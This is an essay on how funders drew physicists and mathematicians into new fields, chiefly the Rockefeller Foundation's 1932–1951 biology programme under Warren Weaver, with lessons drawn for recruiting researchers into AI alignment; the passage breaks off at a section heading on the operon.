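# Recruiting top scientists into a new research field: lessons from molecular biology, operations research and computing for AI alignment

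## Why it is hard to move established scientists into a new field

A new scientific field usually begins with people trained in another field. Several times in the twentieth century, patrons (the foundations, government offices, military services and companies that pay for research) tried to speed this up by drawing physicists and mathematicians into areas that barely existed. The main cases are molecular biology, which studies living things through the structure and behaviour of their molecules; operations research, which uses data and mathematics to improve decisions in organisations; and early computing. Each started as a nascent field, meaning one with few practitioners, few secure jobs and no settled problems or methods.

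AI alignment is in that position today. It is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when people cannot check the work. Researchers also use other definitions, some of which conflict. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a common one, under which an AI's goals, values and behaviours should all match what its creators or operators intend. It adds that scientists do not yet know what coherent goals, if any, current systems have, so in practice most of the research deals with behaviour alone. It is just as unsettled whose values should count, a question that *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, concludes the literature has barely examined.

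Organisations that train and fund alignment researchers say there are too few of them. MATS's call for fellows, *Apply by Jun. 7* (2026), describes reducing the risks from powerful AI as one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges. MATS is a nonprofit that trains such researchers, so it has an interest in saying this, but funders are acting on the same view. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), addressed to the university's science faculty, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) wanted projects that help new talent into work on advanced AI. In September 2026, the same funder gave an initial US$10 million to the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*).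 More money may follow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says the next wave depends on the stock-market listings of AI companies.

Open Philanthropy has looked into how earlier fields attracted people. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, written for the organisation, Luke Muehlhauser (2017) studied the early growth of eight young fields. He chose cases partly because they resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it looked in mid-2016.

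### The obstacles

A physicist or mathematician who changes field gives up an advantage that took years to build. *Off the Beaten Path* (Kelchtermans, Neicu and Veugelers, 2022) describes the choice as a trade-off between risk and reward. Scientists who move lose the chance to turn their accumulated knowledge into papers and defend their reputation, and they don't know whether their old skills will transfer. The more specialised their skills, the more they have to lose. Moving can still be attractive, because a mature subject may be running out of good problems, and research that combines distant areas of knowledge is more likely to produce a big hit, although it also fails more often.

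On this reasoning, the easiest people to recruit are those who think their own subject has little left for them. Jacob Tsimerman, MAISI's scientific director, is one example. He won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July 2026 and immediately announced a move to AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that Tsimerman moved because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing and because he feared that AI could kill everyone.

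A new field also offers few university jobs, because posts belong to departments and a new field seldom has its own. Where promotion depends on a long list of publications, junior scientists have good reason to put off exploring until they hold a permanent post. Kelchtermans and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this among 734 researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, between 1992 and 2001. Each step up the academic ladder made entry into a new field more likely. Patrons therefore face an awkward choice between young scientists, who have the least to unlearn but for whom the move is riskiest, and full professors, who are secure enough to take the risk but have the most expertise to lose.

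A number theorist also inherits a stock of open problems that colleagues already regard as important, while alignment has nothing comparable. In late 2025 the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute held a six-week programme, *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*. Its organisers observed that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but "lack a clear entry point into the subject", and they made drafting guiding questions a primary aim. A commenter on *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled a similar attempt in about 2012 to 2014, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, presented alignment as a mathematical problem and tried to divide it into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy. The institute later mostly gave up on completing its technical agenda in time, and the commenter was no longer sure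 which problems were still open and worth solving.

A newcomer who solves a good problem may still get little credit, because their old colleagues cannot judge the work and they have few new ones. The National Academies' *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005) warned that peer review may fail for interdisciplinary research when it relies mainly on experts in one discipline. Kelchtermans and colleagues cite evidence that grant proposals far from the evaluators' own expertise are less likely to be funded. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that MAISI's approach is to bypass journals when necessary and publish through lecture notes and blogs. Tsimerman's reason is speed. Forgoing journal publication hardly matters for a Fields medallist, but an assistant professor needs work that a promotion committee can recognise.

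These worries can persist even after funding becomes available. Scientists who left physics and biochemistry for molecular biology in the mid-1940s still saw the move as a gamble, according to *A report on scientific branch creation*. Warren Weaver, a programme officer at the Rockefeller Foundation, had begun funding such work more than a decade earlier. A programme officer chooses which fields, people and projects a funder supports.

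### The patron's tools

Patrons have a fairly small set of tools, and each one eases some of these obstacles and leaves others alone.

| Tool | What the patron pays for | Obstacle it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | A person's time, usually early in a career, to train or work in a field for a fixed period | Lost expertise: the fellow can afford to be a beginner |
| Project grant | One named piece of research over a few years, of the patron's choosing | No agreed problems: the choice of projects tells newcomers what someone will support |
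| Institute | A standing organisation with its own posts, seminars and visitors | No secure posts, and no colleagues able to judge the work |
| Summer course | A few weeks of intensive teaching in a field's methods and open questions | Lost expertise and no agreed problems, at a small cost in time |
| Contract | Work that the patron itself needs, such as a machine or an analysis | Colleagues who cannot judge: the customer can see whether the product works |
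| Prize | A result, after somebody has achieved it | Colleagues who cannot judge: outsiders understand a prize even if they do not understand the work |

A fellowship does not provide a job after it ends. MATS offered its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month for about ten weeks. The Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI*, in Toronto, advertised fellowships at C$70,000 to C$90,000 a year for people with doctorates in mathematics, physics and related subjects, on condition that the programme secured funding. Such terms may suit a recent graduate, but a tenured professor would need another reason to accept them.

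Project grants have a different weakness, which is that someone must first be able to specify the project. ARIA, the British government's research agency, supports mathematical ways of verifying, understanding and controlling AI systems through *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which lists 15 projects with budgets of up to £500,000. In a new field, a list like this partly determines what the problems are, rather than sampling from problems that researchers already recognise, as it would in a mature field.

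Institutes and courses help scientists enter a new field by giving them colleagues as much as by giving them money. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, set up with Kennedy Foundation money in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years, enough people to read and criticise one another's work. Henry Manne, a promoter of the economic analysis of law, taught economics to law professors in seminars of several weeks, which they could attend without leaving their jobs. MAISI borrows from both models, since a professor who visits for one semester presumably keeps a post at home.

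### How to tell whether recruitment worked

A programme can fill every place it offers without advancing the science, so it needs to be judged separately on whether people came and stayed after the money ran out, whether it advanced the field, and whether the money or the recruits skewed what the field studied.

The last of these is agenda distortion, a shift in what a field studies caused by its funding or its recruits' habits rather than by the importance of the problems. Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, is an example of a field shaped by its recruits. According to Muehlhauser, many of its early scholars were theologians and philosophers, who tended to care more about duties and less about consequences than doctors did, and who were warier of new medical techniques. American medical schools had almost no ethics teaching materials of their own, so they used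 the newcomers' textbooks, which shaped how later doctors learned to reason. Whether that was a distortion or an overdue correction depends on what one thinks medical ethics should have been about. The same difficulty arises whenever someone accuses a funder of distorting a field.

The question about advance is harder still, partly because of survivorship bias. Histories and memoirs cover the fields that flourished, and little survives of the rest beyond a few grant files. Suppose patrons offered fellowships in forty young fields and ten of them grew. A historian of those ten would find fellowships in every case and might well conclude that fellowships build fields, although the thirty failures had them too. There are probably many such failures. *The origins of new disciplines in biology* starts from the premise that there are always more good ideas than resources to pursue them.

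Philanthropy's records also have this bias. Open Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Success Stories* discusses a casebook that funders consult, which it quotes as covering "100 of the highest-achieving foundation initiatives" since 1900. It finds few cases, if any, in which a foundation's strategy within its chosen sector looked especially clever or crucial; the choice of sector seemed to matter more. That is a useful corrective to accounts that credit brilliant grant-making, but a collection without failures cannot establish the importance of that choice. Foundations that chose badly may have used the same plain strategies in sectors that looked just as promising at the time.

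The other reason is that some recruits would have entered the field without the programme, and the patron can take credit only for the rest. If a fellowship takes in thirty people and twenty remain in the field, but fifteen of those twenty were coming anyway, it supplied five researchers, not twenty. Talented people are especially likely to have come anyway, because they can see an opening for themselves and because selection committees prefer applicants who already show commitment. In Tsimerman's case, for example, neither of the reasons that Gowers reports was a grant or a fellowship, so a patron who now counted Tsimerman as a recruit would be claiming too much.

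Scientists who win grants differ from those who do not, and the same qualities may also make them readier to change direction. Once Kelchtermans and colleagues allowed for this in the Leuven data, funding did not make entry into a new field more likely, which shows how easily a funder could take credit for moves its money did not cause. They did find tentative signs that, among scientists who entered new fields, those with grants moved further from their old work. The data cover research grants at one university, not programmes designed to pull people into a particular field, so the result does not show that such programmes fail.

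### Muehlhauser's survey of eight young fields

Muehlhauser took his candidates from that same casebook, an almanac of American philanthropy, colleagues' suggestions and his own knowledge. He chose cases for their likeness to AI risk research and for the quality of the available histories. The eight he wrote up are bioethics, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), molecular nanotechnology (a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines), neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, American geriatrics, American environmentalism and animal advocacy.

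Muehlhauser's main conclusion is that funders have already tried most of the "obvious" ways to build a field, such as workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, "and those methods often work." His typical example is geriatrics. By 2012 the John A. Hartford Foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million for training and research in the care of old people. Some of what it paid for disappointed, but much of it worked well, and he has little doubt that the field would otherwise have grown much more slowly. He also estimates that $10 million to $20 million in funding for bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics.

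But the bioethicists were also lucky that the medical profession had neglected the subject. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. When scandals and new techniques such as heart transplants created a demand for experts, the people foundations had supported were the ones available. Muehlhauser's impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without philanthropy, though he says this is hard to know. Outside forces mattered even more in other cases. Environmentalism drew on a surge of public concern that no foundation had planned, and the businesses and wealthy individuals who paid to spread neoliberal ideas stood to benefit from them.

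Two of the eight fields in the survey, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, grew very slowly. Philanthropists kept both alive for decades, but neither won much scientific attention. The simplest explanation is that their central claims may be wrong. Muehlhauser suggests, very tentatively, that their advocates also made things worse by courting the general public before they had done much technical work, and by disparaging the scientists in neighbouring fields (cryobiologists and chemists) whom they might have recruited. By one cryonicist's account, which may be biased, cryobiologists retaliated by rewriting their professional society's bylaws to keep cryonicists out. If Muehlhauser is right, a young field can make it harder for scientists to join by making the move look disloyal to their former colleagues.

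Muehlhauser acknowledges that his survey is thin evidence. He examined only bioethics with any thoroughness, wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and warns that his impressions of the seven lesser cases are even more likely to be mistaken. Choosing cases with good histories favours fields that lasted. Two slow-growing fields are not enough to estimate a failure rate, so "often work" means that the methods appear in many successes. The survey does not show how many failures also used them.

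The cases also differ from the problem of moving physicists and mathematicians, since half of the eight are political or advocacy movements. The nearest parallel is probably law and economics, the branch of the conservative legal movement that Manne promoted. Its patrons did retrain established academics, and 16 of the 33 economics students whom one fellowship put through law school went on to academic posts. Those recruits arrived with a finished set of tools and found a subject to which hardly anyone had applied them. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, remembered that "doing great work was easy". Mathematicians who come to alignment still looking for a problem they can work on cannot count on it being that easy.

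## How the Rockefeller Foundation steered scientists into biology, 1932 to 1951

The Rockefeller Foundation's programme in biology is a closer parallel to AI alignment than any of Muehlhauser's eight fields. From 1932 the foundation paid physicists, chemists and a few mathematicians to work on biological problems, and its officers left detailed records of what they chose and why. In *The Management of Science*, Kohler (1976) used those records to reconstruct how the programme worked, including the foundation's internal arguments about whether it was a good idea.

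### From buildings to research projects

In the 1920s, Rockefeller philanthropies gave large sums to science but rarely funded particular research projects. Wickliffe Rose, who ran two of them, the General Education Board and the International Education Board, aimed to "make the peaks higher" by giving a few strong universities money for buildings and endowment and letting them decide what to study. Between 1923 and 1929, the General Education Board gave $12.2 million to the natural sciences in the United States, of which 98% went to nine institutions and only 1.1% was for research as such. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report, 1958* (1958), the physical sciences received nearly four times as much as the biological sciences before 1932, counting only money tied to a particular field.

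The boards kept their distance from research partly out of caution. They answered to no electorate, and before the First World War their right to influence national institutions had been highly controversial. The trustees wanted to avoid accusations of "dictating the course of scientific research", and gifts of buildings and endowment let them spend millions without choosing between scientists' ideas. They did support individuals through fellowships, but left the choice of fellows to committees of the National Research Council, an organisation of American scientists.

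By the middle of the decade, the universities had outgrown this kind of help. According to Kohler's *A Policy for the Advancement of Science* (1978), eight private universities had endowments of between $20 million and $69 million, partly because earlier Rockefeller gifts had helped higher education to expand. These figures worried the boards. Raymond Fosdick, the Rockefellers' chief counsel, concluded that the boards now had too little money to change the quantity of higher education, though they might still improve its quality.

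In 1928 Fosdick reorganised the boards and gave the Rockefeller Foundation responsibility for science, with separate divisions for the main branches of knowledge. The new policy favoured research over teaching and practical application, individuals over institutions, and funding for agreed projects over money that scientists could spend as they liked. Rose bitterly opposed the change and retired the same year.

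At first the natural sciences division carried on much as before. It spent $11.9 million between 1929 and 1932, two-thirds of it still on capital investment and only $368,000 on individual research grants. Under a policy of choosing projects, the division needed a director to choose them, but it had trouble keeping one.

### A mathematician in charge of biology

Max Mason, a mathematical physicist who became the foundation's president in 1930, first gave the job to Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist. Spoehr proposed to develop the basic science behind agriculture, especially forestry, but resigned within a year. Mason then sounded out several eminent scientists, one of whom was interested but would not give up research. In the autumn of 1931 he settled on Warren Weaver, his former student and co-author, who chaired the mathematics department at the University of Wisconsin. If Spoehr had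 stayed, the foundation might have applied the same policy and money to the study of trees. Kohler attributes the choice of field to historical contingency, which is a reason not to credit the programme to foresight.

Weaver was himself a scientist who saw little future in his own line of work. *Warren Weaver* (Rees, 1987) quotes his autobiography, in which he wrote that he loved teaching but "lacked that strange and wonderful creative spark that makes a good researcher". He thought he had risen about as far as he could as a professor of mathematics. When the trustees asked for his ideas, he told them that the most striking progress in science would soon come in biology, and that they should pay to bring the methods and machines of physics into it. He also said he was the wrong man to run such a programme because he had no training as a biologist. They appointed him anyway in January 1932,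 with roughly $2 million a year to spend.

Geneticists, embryologists and hormone researchers were already saying that the next advances in their subjects would come from chemistry, and many had tried such research and found it hard. Weaver contributed an outsider's way of dividing up biology. He looked for large problems and for physical or chemical techniques to apply to them, whereas a trained biologist might have tried to strengthen zoology or botany.

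His first detailed plan, in the autumn of 1932, was much broader than the programme that became famous. It covered the mathematics, physics and chemistry of "vital processes", the same three sciences applied to the earth and atmosphere, genetics, and quantitative psychology. Smaller sections dealt with the structure of matter, physical chemistry and probability theory. But the foundation's income was falling, as the yield on its securities dropped from 6.59% of their book value in 1929 to 4.21% in 1933, and the stock market crash had made it impractical to sell capital. Mason cut psychology and all the smaller sections. That left vital processes, including genetics, and a little earth science, though the trustees ended the earth science work in 1934.

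The foundation's officers had previously looked mainly for outstanding people and institutions, whatever their subject. Under the principles the trustees adopted in 1933, the officers were to choose fields first and then look for the best people within them.

Even the reduced plan needed protection, because many people blamed physical science for the economic slump and some called for a moratorium on research. One Rockefeller trustee wanted to spend a large part of the foundation's money on studying crime. Weaver therefore presented his programme alongside that of Alan Gregg, the director for medical sciences, whose main interest was psychiatry. The joint heading of "psychobiology" let Weaver support basic chemistry and physiology as groundwork for understanding human behaviour. Kohler doubts that an open attempt to fund physical science would have survived in 1933 or 1934.

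Weaver's appeals to the trustees described goals well beyond what his grants could achieve. In a report of February 1934 he asked whether science could bring sex under rational control, cure disorders of the glands and develop a genetics good enough to breed "superior men". This last goal, a eugenic one, was part of the case for the programme that became molecular biology.

### How the project grant worked

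To choose well, Weaver needed to know whom to trust in eight disciplines. At first he relied on the National Research Council's committees and fellowship boards. As he grew more confident, he had advisers survey a field and suggest names, but he sought out and selected applicants himself. He and his staff travelled regularly, and he got to know many of Europe's leading scientists on trips in the early 1930s. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's history of the programme, they also built on contacts from Rose's time, identified researchers whose work already crossed disciplinary boundaries, and persuaded them to take up biological problems. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1938* (1938) lists only four officers in the division, including Weaver.

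Weaver had planned to combine several kinds of support. Fellowships would train newcomers. Former fellows in their first jobs could receive grants of $100 to $1,000 for specific work, and university research committees would distribute larger sums to strengthen science generally. The financial crisis of 1933 and 1934 forced him to suspend both the small grants and the large institutional ones. He fell back on mid-sized project grants, which came to about $6,700 a year and usually lasted three years. Most of them paid physical scientists and biologists to work together on applying a physical technique to a biological problem.

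The foundation saw the project grant as a provisional compromise, but it suited nearly everyone. It was big enough to satisfy trustees who disliked spreading money thinly, and small enough not to look extravagant. Universities paid the overheads. Weaver could pick each project to fit his plan, and often discreetly influence its design, without running anyone's laboratory.

By the end of 1934 he had selected 39 projects:

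| Field | Projects |
|---|---|
| Biochemistry and biophysics | 16 |
| Physiology and embryology | 10 |
| Endocrinology (the study of hormones) and nutrition | 7 |
| Genetics | 6 |

Thirty-one of the 39 were in the United States and eight were in Europe, six of them in biochemistry. If all 39 had received the usual sum, they would have cost about $260,000 a year, roughly an eighth of the annual budget Weaver was offered when he was appointed.

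One of the first grants went to Columbia University in 1934. Harold Urey had discovered a heavy form of hydrogen, and the grant paid for him and a group of biologists and biochemists to investigate uses for heavy water, which contains it. The most useful was tracing food through the body. Until then, biochemists who fed an animal fat or protein lost track of it once it passed through the intestinal wall and mixed with identical compounds already in the body. Chemists could now build heavy atoms into food without changing how the body treated it, and later detect those atoms in the animal's tissues. Hans Clarke and Rudolf Schoenheimer, two Columbia biochemists, developed the method with notable success. In 1938 the foundation gave Columbia another $71,500 over five years, more than twice the usual rate.

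The Swedish chemist Theodor Svedberg received a grant to develop the ultracentrifuge for biochemistry. This machine spins a solution so fast that large molecules such as proteins settle, and their settling speed helps to show their size. Weaver was unusually well placed to appreciate it, because a paper he and Mason had published in 1924 turned out, as Rees explains, to contain the basic mathematical theory of such machines. Rockefeller money later paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States. By the late 1930s a new generation of biochemists, many of them from the foundation's programme, knew how to use both isotopes and the ultracentrifuge.

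Physicists could take part in this work without leaving physics. Physicists at the University of Rochester had built a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, to study the atomic nucleus. In 1938 the foundation gave the university $35,000 over three years for extra physics assistants and supplies, so that the machine could run at night and make radioactive atoms for biologists and doctors. Seven other departments used the atoms. William Astbury, who directed a textile physics laboratory at Leeds, changed subject more than the Rochester physicists did. He had used X-rays to show that wool is elastic because its long protein molecules are folded and can stretch out. With Rockefeller support from 1934, he extended the method to muscle and then began to study nerves and chromosomes.

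These arrangements removed much of the risk of changing fields. A physicist kept a post, a laboratory and a valued skill, and worked with a biologist who knew which questions were worth asking. But the physicist could also easily return to physics when the grant ran out. Kohler does not count how many stayed in biology, so his study is better evidence that project grants produced collaboration than that they produced permanent recruits.

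### The argument over planned research

In December 1933 the trustees approved the new programmes but appointed a committee under Fosdick to consider whether the foundation was on the right course. Fosdick asked a group of scientists for their opinion of Weaver's work. Mason had nominated academic biologists, but Fosdick chose Simon Flexner, the director of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, as chairman, perhaps because he knew Flexner disliked the foundation's programmes.

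Flexner's institute let its department heads pursue whatever they thought important, and he believed that science should work that way. He argued that a plan backed by so much money would shut out some kinds of research and tempt scientists into others for the grants, whatever their real interests. He suspected that Weaver and Mason had already imposed their ideas on some laboratories and had framed some projects to fit the foundation's scheme rather than because the work was feasible. He considered physical and chemical methods general tools, and thought that using them did not amount to a new programme. He also found it "anomalous" that mathematicians and physicists should have so much power over biology and medicine.

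Henry Dakin, who ran a private laboratory in physiological chemistry, objected to planning on principle. He wanted "less plan" and "more scientific opportunism", because he thought good problems arose from the interests of the people working on them. William Howell, a retired physiologist from Johns Hopkins University, also feared that favoured programmes would damage scientists' independence. But he did not want the foundation simply to follow scientific fashion, as he thought it had in the past. He proposed setting some long-range goals and endowing a few strong institutions to pursue them.

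Fosdick wrote privately that he had got very little from the reports beyond a general feeling that the programme was good if properly limited. He considered the dispute between planned and unplanned research an old one that the foundation had settled in 1928.

He took more notice of David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School and a trustee, who supported the programme but thought Weaver and Mason were promising too much. Edsall expected "a slow, painstaking accumulation of knowledge" that might prove profoundly important in a few decades. He saw no dependable evidence that large spending would bring quick results, so he thought the foundation should back promising projects, even expensive or risky ones, without rushing into a comprehensive scheme in the hope that money alone would produce discoveries. Fosdick had similar doubts. That March he had invited Weaver to his home and warned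 him against being too zealous with the trustees and against supporting "bizarre" or "esoteric" projects.

Fosdick's report of December 1934 kept the programme but told its officers to be more sceptical. Fosdick wrote that if a foundation announced an interest in astronomy, plenty of institutions would develop "a zeal" for it, and that trustees with the best intentions might choose the wrong subject. He was describing agenda distortion, but he had still decided that the foundation should go on choosing subjects. He relied on the officers' good judgement as a safeguard, which did not remove the incentive that worried Flexner.

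The accompanying budget cuts gave the officers more control, because a growing share of the remaining money went to projects that Weaver and his colleagues had chosen. The trustees abolished the research funds that universities could spend as they wished, and cut fellowships that did not serve the special programmes, including some in mathematics and physical science. They also told officers to wind up older commitments as quickly as the foundation's obligations and dignity allowed.

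Kohler thinks the Depression helped Weaver by forcing the foundation to cut earth science, colloid chemistry and other subjects that would probably have been distractions, which left a programme with one theme. When the foundation's finances recovered, that theme and the subjects closest to it grew fastest. The argument is persuasive about concentration, since Weaver would hardly have given up so many of his own interests voluntarily. But it does not explain why the choice of biology turned out well, because Mason could have produced an equally focused programme by keeping earth science and dropping biology.

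Weaver's own assessment in 1936 supported part of Flexner's argument. He admitted that a considerable share of the money had increased the amount of research in the chosen fields without significantly changing its nature or quality. He based his claim of success on a smaller group of projects, including those of Astbury and the chemist Linus Pauling, which he believed would otherwise have gone in a different direction. Historians have since disputed how much difference the programme made.

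### Why Weaver did not build biophysics

By 1937 the foundation could afford to be more ambitious. Fosdick, now its president, moved hormones, nutrition and the biology of sex to Gregg's division, and Weaver used the opportunity to press for more organic and physical chemistry. The foundation also made some large grants again. In 1938 it offered the University of Chicago $1.5 million for a permanent endowment for biological research if the university raised another $500,000. That offer made up more than half of the $2.83 million that the natural sciences division appropriated that year. Project grants were still characteristic of Weaver's approach, but they no longer accounted for most of the money.

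Weaver judged fields much as an investor might, favoring those that had already had some success and had plenty of room to grow. A field also had to be able to produce results without enormous spending, yet not be so well funded that more money would make little difference. Nutrition failed this last test because government agencies and drug companies already funded it. He thought experimental embryology was healthy but small, and was content to leave it that way. Biochemistry, cell physiology and genetics easily met his criteria. They had established problems, good laboratories and a supply of recruits, and new physical techniques were allowing scientists to study unexplored parts of them.

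The Rockefeller Foundation's programme brought physics into biology, but when Weaver wrote to advise a new foundation in October 1938, he described biophysics as "still for the most part an orphan subject". It had no agreed core of problems and methods, no recognised academic standing, and no departments or outstanding investigators of its own. Able young physicists were interested, he wrote, but hesitated to enter a profession that offered no reasonable chance of a permanent job. Three-year project grants could not solve this. To create a discipline, a patron would have had to endow professorships, build laboratories, and recruit and train people systematically, which the Rockefeller Foundation was unwilling to do. Weaver recommended biophysics to donors with faith and patience.

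The foundation made its offer to Chicago in the same year, so lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. But Chicago already had departments of zoology, physiology and biochemistry that could use an endowment. In biophysics, the foundation would have paid for posts before there were many people to fill them, and waited years for results to show the trustees.

Weaver's spending figures in the Rockefeller Foundation's 1958 report are consistent with this preference. Between 1932 and 1959 the programme spent $48.9 million on experimental biology. Nearly half was basic support for biology as a whole. Of the rest, about $10.7 million went to work joining biology to chemistry, $3.3 million to work joining it to physics, and less than $500,000 to work joining it to mathematics. Weaver warned that the categories overlap, but the gap between chemistry and physics is too wide for that to matter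 much. A few physicists changed field with the foundation's help, notably Max Delbrück, whom it supported from 1937. But physics mostly contributed instruments to biology, and the people who used them worked in disciplines where jobs already existed.

The scheme did change who worked on biochemical problems. Few recipients of project grants in biochemistry and biophysics were conventional biochemists, and the older leaders of American biochemistry were notably absent. Most recipients were chemists, physiologists, physicists, mathematicians or other biologists, because Weaver believed that outsiders were doing the most promising work. He was willing to bypass a discipline's leaders, but he still relied on its departments to employ the next generation.

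### A name and an exit

Weaver's programme went by several names before one lasted. "Vital processes" confused people, so in 1934 the trustees urged Weaver to call it "experimental biology", which was clearer but could describe almost any laboratory work on living things. The foundation's 1938 report announced that a new branch of science, "molecular biology", was gradually coming into being. Rees believes this was probably the first use of the term. The report described eight grants under that heading, including those for Columbia's heavy atoms, Astbury's X-rays, the cyclotron at Rochester, and work at New York University with a pair of glass needles fine enough to pull a chromosome out of a cell. The foundation had named the field by grouping together projects it was already funding, before most of the scientists working in it thought of themselves as belonging to a field.

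The Rockefeller Archive Center dates the programme from 1933 to 1951. Research had advanced quickly, especially during the Second World War, and by the 1950s government and industry were funding molecular biology on a scale the foundation could not match. Weaver planned the foundation's withdrawal from the field himself. He urged it to turn to agriculture, where plant breeders could use the new biology to grow more food.

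The foundation withdrew gradually. Its special effort to develop the field ended in 1951, but some grants continued. In 1958 it was still paying for crystallography at Oxford, electron microscopy in Brussels and genetics in several countries, and Weaver wrote of the 1933 programme as one that the foundation had followed ever since. He later put the programme's total cost at roughly $90 million, but his accounts show that almost a third of this went to agriculture and another 5.5% to research on viruses. Experimental biology itself received $48.9 million over 27 years.

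The government agencies that took over also gave grants for particular projects, but they handled far more applications and relied on panels of scientists to judge them. In Kohler's view, this left their officers with much less freedom than Weaver had to choose a direction and seek out scientists to pursue it.

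## Whether Rockefeller money created molecular biology, and what it distorted

The Rockefeller Foundation's own accounts give it a good deal of credit. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, research the foundation funded enabled molecular biology to emerge as a field in the 1930s and 1940s. The foundation's guide for other funders credits Weaver's networking and targeted grants with launching the field. *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation* (Gilliam, 2023) makes the milder claim that the foundation "helped bootstrap" it. Historians have argued since 1982 about which description is closer to the truth, and the answer matters to anyone who wants to copy Weaver.

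### The Nobel count

Gilliam's most striking evidence is that 18 Nobel Prizes went to molecular biology between 1954 and 1965, and the recipients of 15 of them had received Rockefeller money. Weaver reckoned that the money had arrived, on average, more than nineteen years before the prize, so the foundation was not simply backing people who were already famous. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, makes a similar argument about Rockefeller support for medical research in general, much of which reached scientists early in their careers.

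In some cases the link between grant and discovery is close. Kohler notes that the foundation supported George Beadle and Boris Ephrussi's early work in genetics. In the early 1940s it also paid for Beadle and Edward Tatum's experiments on how genes govern an organism's chemistry. Beadle and Tatum shared a Nobel Prize in 1958.

The count is good evidence that Weaver and his officers could recognise talent early. Showing that their money made the difference would require a comparison with scientists of similar ability who received none of it, and there may have been few of those. Before the Second World War, the large private foundations were the most important patrons of American academic science. Suppose four-fifths of the able people in the field had held a Rockefeller grant or fellowship at some point. Recipients would then have won about 14 of the 18 prizes even if the money had made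 no difference.

There is no Nobel Prize for molecular biology, so somebody had to decide afterwards which prizes in medicine and chemistry belonged to it. The nineteen-year gap is the best evidence of early selection, but it also weakens the connection between a grant and the prizewinning work, because other patrons had plenty of time to contribute.

Gilliam anticipates the objection that Weaver was lucky and points to Weaver's later turn to agriculture, which led to "miracle rice", a high-yielding variety. Two successes make luck a less convincing explanation and suggest that Weaver was good at spotting promising fields, but they don't show how quickly molecular biology would have grown without the money.

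### Abir-Am's objection and the replies

Pnina Abir-Am, a historian of science, challenged the usual story that Rockefeller money created molecular biology in a 1982 article, *The Discourse of Physical Power and Biological Knowledge in the 1930s*. According to the summary in García Deister's *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011), the foundation chose capable scientists who were also good administrators, and paid them to apply tools from physics to biological problems in the hope of rapid progress. Abir-Am called this the "colonisation" of biology by physics. In Abir-Am's view, it hastened the molecular study of life but did not directly produce the discipline that took shape in the 1960s, which depended on a new arrangement of power and knowledge between physics and biology. The foundation's contribution to that arrangement was, on this account,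 more apparent than real.

Four historians replied in the same journal in 1984. John Fuerst argued that physics had defined the problems molecular biologists would study, as well as supplying techniques. Edward Yoxen doubted that transferring technology was central to the programme. He had earlier written that the foundation selected problems, methods and experimental systems, and so changed what biologists accepted as an explanation. Robert Olby discussed Weaver's support for Astbury and Pauling, and Ditta Bartels asked whether the funding policy had succeeded.

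Abir-Am replied that Fuerst and Yoxen had confused the foundation's philosophy with its practice. Its officers may well have believed that physics and chemistry would one day explain life, a view Abir-Am considered slightly old-fashioned, but that belief did not determine how they gave out grants. In practice, they organised a transfer of techniques. In the reply's title, Abir-Am accused the other side of "deterministic sociology and apologetic history".

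In *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, Olby (1990) accepts that physicists' higher status affected their dealings with biologists, but is not convinced that a conquest led by instruments lacked biological thinking. The founders' training also casts doubt on the word "conquest". Of the eleven Olby lists, only Francis Crick, Max Delbrück and Maurice Wilkins trained purely as physicists. Three others trained in both physics and chemistry, and the remaining five in chemistry, medicine or biology. Physicists also did not always dominate the collaborations that the foundation arranged. In its spectroscopy projects at Chicago and Utrecht, which used light to analyse biological substances, progress depended on an active biologist, and the Chicago work suffered when it had none.

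Much of the disagreement comes from the name. Olby points out that Weaver and Astbury used "molecular biology" broadly, for the study of life's large molecules with whatever instruments would reveal their structure. After James Watson and Crick proposed the double helix of DNA in 1953, the term came to mean, more narrowly, the study of how DNA stores hereditary information and how cells use it to make proteins. The foundation plainly paid for a good deal of molecular biology in the broad sense. Its connection with the narrower field is less direct, and comes largely from people and methods it had supported for other reasons.

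Whether molecular biology was even a discipline is debatable. Olby notes that it had no societies or international congresses of its own. The *Journal of Molecular Biology* started in 1959 because a publisher, Kurt Jacoby of Academic Press, talked scientists into it.

The two sides were therefore closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Abir-Am granted that the foundation sped up the use of physical methods in biology, and the defenders could show little more than that with confidence. Kohler's account narrows the gap further, because Weaver never set out to build a discipline. Speeding up the work may be enough for a patron who wants discoveries from any department. But none of the historians established how many years sooner the work happened because of the foundation.

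### The operon as a test

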